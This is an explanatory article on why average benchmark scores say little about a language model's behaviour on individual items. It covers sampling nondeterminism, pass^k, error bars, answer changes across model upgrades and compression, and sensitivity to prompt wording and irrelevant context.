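# When average benchmark scores fail to predict what an AI model does in a single case

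## What does a benchmark score say about a single case?

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for grading the answers. A tester gives every item to the model, grades the answers (usually as right or wrong) and averages the grades into an aggregate score, such as 90% accuracy. HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164 items, and MATH, a set of competition problems, has 5,000. Some benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives agents customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and grades each attempt largely by checking whether the company's database ended up in the one correct state.

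Developers use aggregate scores to compare models, but someone about to rely on a model usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether it will get a particular tax question right or refuse a particular dangerous request. An average can be accurate without showing this. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a model that gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology on a biology test, so the overall score describes neither. Such differences are common, though usually smaller. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the items of many benchmarks by subject and compared 15 models in pairs. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of the average gap within subjects was 4.70 points.

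One can divide the score further, from subjects to topics to individual items. But even on a single item, a model may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another.

### Why one prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. Each token depends on the text before it, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

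Even at temperature zero, which should remove chance, a model's output often varies between runs. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The resulting tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

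Researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model was tested on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. With a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or almost three problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, the deviation fell to zero. On the larger MATH500 set, still at 16 bits, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although the length of its answer to a given problem varied by some 2,800 tokens.

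Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size in small models. They ran each text through a model alone, then alone again, then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed exactly. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and every change fell where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. A rate of 0.19% sounds negligible, but an answer contains many steps. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed in at least one token between the solo and the batched run. (A different token need not mean a different final result.)

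The same batch size on the same machine repeats the same arithmetic, so this variation is not strictly random, but a customer of a hosted model cannot control how many other people are using it. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying output. Many current models don't let the customer choose temperature zero anyway. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that reasoning models offer users no temperature setting, and according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

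It therefore makes sense to describe a model's performance on an item by its per-item success probability, p, which is the chance that the model gives an acceptable answer on any one attempt at that item under fixed settings. This chance includes effects the user cannot control, such as server load. If 9 out of 10 repeated attempts give acceptable answers, the estimate of p is 0.9.

### Three meanings of "a single case"

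People who ask how a model will behave "in a single case" may have one of three things in mind.

A single case may mean one response. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug gets one answer, which is either right or wrong. Before the model writes it, anyone predicting whether it will be right can only give a probability, and the correct probability to give is p, if they know it.

A single case may mean one fixed request. Suppose a company sends the same prompt to a model ten thousand times a day. The company needs to know p, the probability that the model succeeds on that prompt, because it will see about a thousand failures a day if p is 0.9 and none if p is 1.

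Or they may mean one request in all its wordings. Each wording is a slightly different prompt with its own p, so the case is a collection of probabilities. The average may matter most for ordinary users, but for a dangerous request the lowest probability of a safe answer matters more, because an attacker can try one wording after another.

The value of p can be 1 for one wording of a request and 0 for another, so evidence about one wording does not automatically carry over to its paraphrases. Some benchmarks combine results from different wordings. In *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer at temperature 1, while the agent runs at temperature 0. Repeating a task keeps the customer's situation and wishes the same but lets the customer's words vary, so the task's success rate covers more than one fixed prompt but not every possible wording.

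### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose two models each take a benchmark of 1,000 items. Model A has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly. Model B always answers 900 of the items correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. Both have an expected score of 90%.

Model A has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, and asking again will usually fix a failure. Model B always succeeds on nine requests in ten and always fails on the rest, however many times the user tries. If the user can recognise a correct answer, A is better, since at least one of two attempts will succeed 99% of the time. B is better if the user cannot check answers but knows which items it fails on. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

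The reason lies in a short identity, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses to separate the sources of noise in benchmark results. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a randomly chosen item and a single answer to it, the variance of the score is mean × (1 − mean), and it splits into two parts:

mean × (1 − mean) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across items

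To prove this, we add the two terms. The average of p(1 − p) is the mean minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus the squared mean, so their sum is the mean minus the squared mean. The average of p(1 − p) is the variance within items, which measures how much the result on one item changes when the model answers it again. The variance of p is the variance between items, which measures how much harder some items are for the model than others.

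For both models the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of this is within items for Model A and between items for Model B, whose within-item term is zero because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. Model B's between-item term is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. The total depends only on the mean score, so the score doesn't show how much of the total is within items and how much is between them. With one answer per item, the tester sees about 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones for either model, and can't tell whether a wrong answer was bad luck or certain to happen.

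Changing the temperature can shift variance between the within-item and between-item parts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test with one-token answers, on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every p above one half becomes 1 and every other p becomes 0, so the variance within items disappears and the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature can also change the score itself. On such a test, model A would score 100% at temperature zero, while model B would stay at 90%. Wang found a similar shift in real data when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was within items at temperature 0.8 and between items at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

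Real models seem to lie somewhere between A and B. Wang estimated success rates item by item for groups of models with similar accuracy, and found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution with m the mean score, fitted them well. Most items have success rates near 0 or 1, and some lie in between. For a mean of 90%, this curve splits the variance exactly in half, 0.045 and 0.045. If model C follows this curve, roughly 62% of its items have a p above 0.99, and about 8% have a p below one half. Pooling several models probably smooths the distribution, so an individual model may be closer to B than C is. Wang also found that the split between near-certain success and near-certain failure becomes sharper as accuracy rises.

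### What repetition reveals

Running the benchmark a second time is enough to tell A from B. About 180 of A's 1,000 items will change from right to wrong or the reverse, and none of B's will. The difference grows with more runs. Model A has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of getting a randomly chosen item right eight times in a row. Model B has a 90% chance, because any item it gets right once, it always gets right.

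| | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Variance within items | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Variance between items | 0 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Expected flips between two runs | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Eight successes in a row | 43% | 76% | 90% |

Yao and colleagues introduced this measure for agents as pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run tests and keep whichever solution works, while pass^k suits a customer-service desk, where every customer needs the right outcome. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task several times and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only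 successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.5.

Pass^k is the average of p^k across items, so it lies between the mean score to the power k and the mean score itself. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes the inequality for the lower limit as a diagnostic. Model A is at the lower limit and model B is at the upper one. For k = 2, pass^k exceeds the lower limit by exactly the variance in p between items, so two runs per item are enough to estimate that variance.

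In the original results, GPT-4o, then the strongest model tested, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks. It succeeded on all eight attempts at slightly under 25% of the tasks. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the eight-attempt figure would have been about 2%. If the model had been like B, it would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o was in between. It nearly always solved some tasks, but the outcome was uncertain on many others.

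Attempts that aren't independent and errors in the benchmark can both distort this reading. Repeated runs at temperature zero on an idle machine may be copies of one answer, which makes any model look like B. An item with a wrong answer key produces a p near 0 that has nothing to do with the model's ability. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

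Repeated runs have since become common in research on agents. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents on the upkeep of industrial equipment, adopted pass^k because operators there cannot keep retrying until something works. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports both pass@k and pass^k and treats a wide gap between them as a sign that a model can do a task but not dependably. With k = 8, model A would score almost 100% on pass@k and 43% on pass^k, while model B would score the same on both. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate, which would give 0.81 for A and 1 for B. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) keeps the results separate for each task, so testers can see which ones an agent solves every time, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer. Still,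 according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the single-attempt rate, too often from one run.

The broadest recent measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models five times per task. The models ranged from early 2024 to mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus four times the variance within items. Model A would score 0.64 and model B would score 1. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. This is hard to reconcile with the sharper split that Wang found in more accurate models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which would matter most in long, open-ended agent work. Part of the explanation may also be that consistent failure raises the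 score as much as consistent success, so a model that fails every task every time gets a 1.

### What an error bar covers

Careful reports give a benchmark score with an error bar, which shows how precisely the model's average score is known. A narrow error bar doesn't mean that individual answers are reliable. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items, and uses the score to estimate the model's mean score over that population. With n items scored right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of mean × (1 − mean) / n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 90% on 1,000 items, the interval is 90% ± 1.9 points. The formula contains only the mean and the number of items, so models A and B get the same error bar.

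More items shrink the bar for any model, and four times as many will halve it. Repeats work differently. If the model answers each item K times and the tester averages the results, the variance of the score becomes

(variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

Sampling ten answers per item cuts A's error bar from 1.9 points to 0.6 but leaves B's unchanged, because B's uncertainty comes entirely from which items are in the sample. In Miller's example, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds.

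The formula also assumes that items are independent, and many are not. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. A model tends to get the versions of one question right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error almost doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage, it tripled.

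Adding items to a benchmark doesn't narrow the uncertainty about a particular item. With 100,000 items, the error bar around 90% would be about 0.2 points on either side. Model A would still get each item wrong one time in ten, and model B, if the proportions held, would always get 10,000 of them wrong. The standard error shrinks as the number of items grows, but the variance of a single answer stays at 0.09.

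Measuring a model's success rate p on one item requires running that item many times. Eight successes in a row are weak evidence that p is 1, since an item with p = 0.9 produces them 43% of the time. The chance of an unbroken run at p = 0.9 doesn't drop below 5% until the run reaches 29 successes. Ruling out the much rarer failures that matter when a request is hazardous takes far more.

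## How many answers change between models with similar scores?

When a company replaces one model with another that has the same score, the score only loosely limits how many results change. If each model gets a share *a* of the items right, the share that both get right can be anything from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Illusion of Equivalency* and give the example of two models with 60% accuracy, which may both be right on as few as 20% of the items or as many as 60%. If they are both right on only 20%, then one is right and the other wrong on 80% of the items. At 90% accuracy, the results can differ on at most 20% of the items. This maximum keeps falling as accuracy rises, but even two models at 99% could fail on entirely different items.

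### Three upgrades of a commercial model

Vendors retire old models on a schedule, so their customers have to move to newer ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how such a move changes the results on individual items. They compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, treating each pair as an upgrade from the older model to the newer one. Their 900 items came from three benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 from IFBench (following exact instructions about the output). Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, each model answered every item 50 times under the same settings, which gave 135,000 answers in total and an estimate of p for each model on each item.

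Fifty answers still leave some noise in each estimate, so Xu and Wu needed a rule for deciding which items had really changed.

1. For each item, count the right answers from the old and the new model and apply Fisher's exact test. This gives the probability of a split at least as uneven if both models had the same p. An item that drops from 40 right answers in 50 to 30 gets a probability of about 0.05.
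2. Correct for the number of items. With 500 items and a cut-off of 0.05, up to 25 or so would pass by luck even if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the n probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one (at rank k) that is no larger than 0.05 × k/n, and accepts that item and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted items should then be false alarms.
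3. Of the accepted items, keep those whose success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. These have reliably improved or reliably regressed.
4. Among the rest, count an item as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points either way. Everything else is inconclusive.
5. Check the whole procedure on shuffled labels. Pool the 100 results for each item, deal them at random into two groups of 50, and run the procedure again. After shuffling there is no real difference to find, so any change it reports is a false alarm.

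Xu and Wu ran 1,000 shuffles for each upgrade and benchmark. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure found no changed items, so sampling noise can't explain their results. The shuffles don't rule out that OpenAI changed how it ran its servers during those two weeks, because Xu and Wu finished querying each model before starting the next.

The table gives the change in score in percentage points and the share of items in each class in percent.

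| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
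| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 21.7 |

In every comparison, results improved on some items and worsened on others. The largest gain was 7.3 points on Omni-MATH hard, where 17% of the items got reliably better and 6% got reliably worse. On IFBench, the score fell only 2 points from GPT-5.4 to Sol, but 24% of the items changed. Scores rose in six of the nine comparisons, so a company that looked only at the average would have accepted the new model in all six, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items got reliably worse.

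Successive changes can also undo each other. On Omni-MATH hard, 23% of the items changed in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. (With 100 items, each percentage point is a single problem.)

Lowering the 20-point minimum to 10 points adds at most 2 percentage points to the share of changed items, because with 50 answers per model, a shift of less than 20 points seldom passes the significance test. The experiment may well have missed many real but smaller changes.

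These shares don't carry over to easier benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that left the models room to improve. They screened 30 items from each of eleven candidates, counting those that at least one of the three models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Omni-MATH hard had 21 such items, IFBench 17 and SuperGPQA 13. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, had 8, and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, had 2. If all the models get nearly every item either right almost every time or wrong almost every time, an upgrade will probably change far fewer answers. The same goes for a company whose requests are mostly easy for both versions.

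### When the grading rule decides

The IFBench figures depend heavily on what counts as an acceptable answer. The official grading program gives each answer a strict grade, based on the answer as written, and a loose grade, based on the same checks after the program tidies the formatting in a fixed way.

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%, while the loose score fell by 0.04 points. Almost all of the strict score's drop came from formatting failures. Out of 15,000 answers per model, the number that failed on format alone rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number of plainly wrong answers rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

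Someone reading the answers on a screen would lose almost nothing from this upgrade. For a company that uses software to parse the answers, the 3.9 points are a real loss, because an answer the software can't parse is as bad as a wrong one. So p depends on the grading rule as well as the model and the item, and a change in p may matter to only some users.

### What one answer per model misses

Many comparisons of model versions use a single answer per item. To see what this misses, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 stored answers at random for each model and item. Their full procedure had found 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons. The single answers showed no flip on 232 of these, just over half, and a flip in the wrong direction on another 18. They produced 396 flips in total, 51 of them on items where the two models were practically equivalent.

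Suppose an upgrade raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 30% to 70%. If the old and new models each answer once, they will still both be right or both be wrong 42% of the time, and 9% of the time the old model will be right and the new one wrong.

An earlier study of small open models, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), found similar figures. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items with ten answers each. Scores rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, while results changed on 21% and 28% of the items. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law. These models scored only 37% to 48%, so they still had room to improve on MMLU-Pro, which the GPT models no longer had.

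Cacioli then compared single answers from the two Llama models at temperature zero. The answers showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 items that had reliably changed. They differed on 329 items, of which 83 had not reliably changed. Those 83 are 25% of the flagged items but only about 5% of the unchanged ones. The paper mistakenly reports the 25% as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged, and Xu and Wu repeat the figure.

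Cacioli's test for a reliable change is also much looser than Xu and Wu's. It uses the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of the difference and counts anything beyond 1.96 as real. The study used one standard error for all items in a comparison, and by its stated thresholds, a gain or loss of two right answers out of ten counts as reliable. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their scores on it would still differ by at least that much about half the time, so the 21% and 28% probably include a lot of noise.

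### Models from different developers

Successive versions from one developer presumably have much in common. Yang and Wang (2026) compared a wider range of models in *Benchmark Illusion*, using stored answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Any two models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro items and 17% to 32% of the GPQA items.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Xu and Wu's, because they include items on which both models were wrong but chose different options, and they rest on one answer per item. Outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, though by much less than 16%. Yang and Wang therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the disagreement can't be noise because the models ran with fixed prompts and no random sampling. The disagreement must also shrink as scores rise.

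Models that disagree on some questions can still fail together on others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three sets of questions about what follows from, or best explains, a short text. All 32 models contradicted the human answer on 38 items in the first set, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. Some items may be hard or have doubtful human answers, but either way a second model is a weaker check on the first than the disagreement rates suggest.

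These differences have consequences when researchers use models to label data. Suppose a model reads patients' records and marks those that mention a side effect, and a researcher then uses the marks to estimate whether a new drug causes it. If the model misses side effects more often among patients who took the drug, the drug will look safer than it is, however accurate the marks are overall. Yang and Wang simulated this with 10,000 patients and a true effect of 1.0:

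| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two accurate labellers have almost the same score, but one misses most of the effect and the other overestimates it. The least accurate labeller gives a better estimate than either, though only slightly better than one of them.

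The same problem appears in real data. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, the estimated effect on social-studies writing was 0.44 when human graders scored the essays. When eight language models graded them instead, the estimates were all positive but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human graders did not produce the estimate closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that the news linked officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

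The eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and Yang and Wang don't show that the models had similar benchmark scores, so differences in ability may explain part of the spread. Still, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also found a reversed sign in one of three political science studies it re-analysed. The choice of model mattered less where the models made similar errors. A statistical correction using a hand-labelled sample removed the bias in all three studies, although its estimates can be imprecise when the sample is small.

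### Compressed copies of the same model

Answers also flip when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, most often by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. In 2024, the usual evidence that compression did no harm was an unchanged benchmark score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

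Gains nearly balance losses, even though on a four-option question a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes may move to another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more often because the model's two leading options are closer in probability when it is wrong. With one 4-bit scheme, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. If a model like this started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would lose 30 of them. It would also change about 53 of its 400 wrong answers, and if 40% of those moved to the right option, it would gain 21. Its score would fall by only 0.9 points despite 51 flips.

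Some of these flips would have happened without compression. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model twice on about 25,000 items at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the serving software or the processors raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. For quantized versions of the model, it was between 4.5% and 12.6%.

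Kübler and colleagues also object that a flip rate does not show whether a model has got worse. They use a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every item on which the two models have the same result. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. One 8-bit version of the Llama model flipped 8.7% of the items, split almost evenly, and lost no accuracy. Another flipped 9.0%, with roughly 1,240 losses to 1,040 gains. Its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but equally good models would produce such an uneven split less than once in 50,000 tries.

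In other cases, the number of changed answers is a much worse guide to the change in accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures the flip rate, which is how often compression changes a model's top choice for the next token. On GSM8K, two ways of removing weights from a small Gemma model changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A low flip rate is therefore good evidence that a compressed copy behaves like the original, but a high one is little evidence of which of the two is better. Flips still matter to a customer who has checked the original's answers on particular items, even if the copy is just as accurate.

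### Can one spot regressions in advance?

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that predict which requests an upgrade is likely to break. They studied five upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one answer from each model at temperature zero. They counted a regression whenever the old model's answer was right and the new model's was wrong.

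Regressions tend to happen on items the old model was already unsure about for multiple-choice questions, but not for code. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen item that did not regress, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

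The new model's confidence did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But this figure covers only items that the old model got right, and anyone who knows which items those are has the correct answers and can grade the new model directly. Across all items, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but it can't distinguish a new failure from an item that both models get wrong.

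For code and harder mathematics, signals that compare the two versions sometimes help. One measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Without using the right answers, it reached 0.76 on HumanEval for one upgrade but 0.52 for another. No signal worked best across all tasks and upgrades, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. These comparisons also require the models' internal probabilities, which customers of closed models usually can't see in full. Another approach, which needs fewer resources, is to compare a model with a lower-precision copy of itself. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that, in small models, disagreement between the copies revealed errors no better than the model's own uncertainty did.

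Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some regressions but undoes some of the upgrade's fixes. In one upgrade of a Llama model, it caught 31% of the regressions on a set of programming tasks but produced no clear net gain. The clearest success was a Gemma upgrade on HumanEval, where it caught 29% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. However, Sheng and Lu chose the risk signal for that result after seeing the results.

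## How much do wording and surrounding text change the answer?

Changing the prompt can change whether the same model succeeds, because the success probability p applies only to one exact prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording, format or surrounding text changes but the task does not.

### Early results

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how accuracy changes when only the prompt's format changes. A prompt might have the label "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" before a blank. Sclar and colleagues used rules to generate equivalent versions with different capitals, spaces, separators or option numbering. For each of 53 classification tasks, they tried ten formats and compared the best accuracy with the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points,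 and the largest they found was 76, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B. On GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 and the largest was 56.

A 76-point change in accuracy means that at least 76% of the items changed. A small change in accuracy tells us much less.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks. Small edits had large and erratic effects. When GPT-3.5 was asked which of two words was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. With another wording of the same question, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 55% to 24%.

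One proposal is to report three scores over many wordings: the maximum, the average and a combination of the two. The maximum suits a developer who can find the best instruction and keep using it. The average shows how well a model performs with wordings nobody has tuned. The combined score is maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), which is lower for a model whose best wording scores far above its typical one. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 74% and an average of 17%, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%. But all three scores average over items, so a model that got 80% with every wording would look perfectly stable even if it got different items right each time.

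### Newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models. They added typos, stray characters, irrelevant remarks and paraphrases to existing benchmarks. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or split words, cost Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase cost them 0.4 and 5.7. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

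Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in results into between-item and within-item parts, as Wang did, but they altered the prompt instead of repeating the same attempt. The within-item part was more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits on the prompt's effect because they ran each prompt only once, so the shares also include ordinary variation between runs.

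The clearest results on how paraphrasing affects single items come from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a model reword the questions in four benchmarks, discarded rewordings that failed two automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% had at least two different results across wordings. Each result was right, wrong or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. On GSM8K, where GPT-4.1 scored 94%, the most common result differed from the original for 3.1% of the questions, and 15.1% had at least two different results.

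Averages sometimes change too, especially on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's imagined creatures are. Across six wordings, GPT-6 Astra's mean score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra with the standard wording but lower when the prompt said the creature had "evolved". That word arguably changes the task, and each mean is based on only ten responses. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, four models showed no reliable change in how often they made "subject-first" choices across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first.

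### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text in front of unchanged questions. They made 10,000 "words" out of random letters and used them to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. This text contains no information about any question, so ideally it would have no effect on the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), and 190 from GPQA Diamond. At temperature 1, each model answered each question 20 times without a context and twice after each of the ten contexts, so both conditions had 20 answers. They turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off.

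For each question, let Δ be the share of right answers with the contexts minus the share without them. There are two summary measures:

- **Instability** is the average of |Δ| over all questions. If one question gains 20 points and another loses 20, the average score stays the same but the instability is 20.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most.

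Both measures come out above zero even if the contexts have no effect. When p is 0.5 in both conditions, two sets of 20 answers differ by about 13 points on average by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues resampled the answers given without a context, treated some of them as if they had followed one, and computed both measures 1,000 times. They then subtracted the averages from the observed figures. This correction reduced the loss for GPT-5.5's worst-hit tenth on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 points to 10.0.

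If anything, the correction is too large. Chance differences sometimes cancel real ones, so the average of |real + chance| can't be more than the sum of the averages of |real| and |chance|. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the answers to identify the worst-hit tenth and the other half to measure its loss. This second method gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including 12.0 instead of 10.0 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro.

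The table gives the corrected results. All columns but the last are for MMLU-Pro, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Score without context (%) | Change in score | Instability | Loss in worst-hit tenth | Largest such loss on any of the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
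| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
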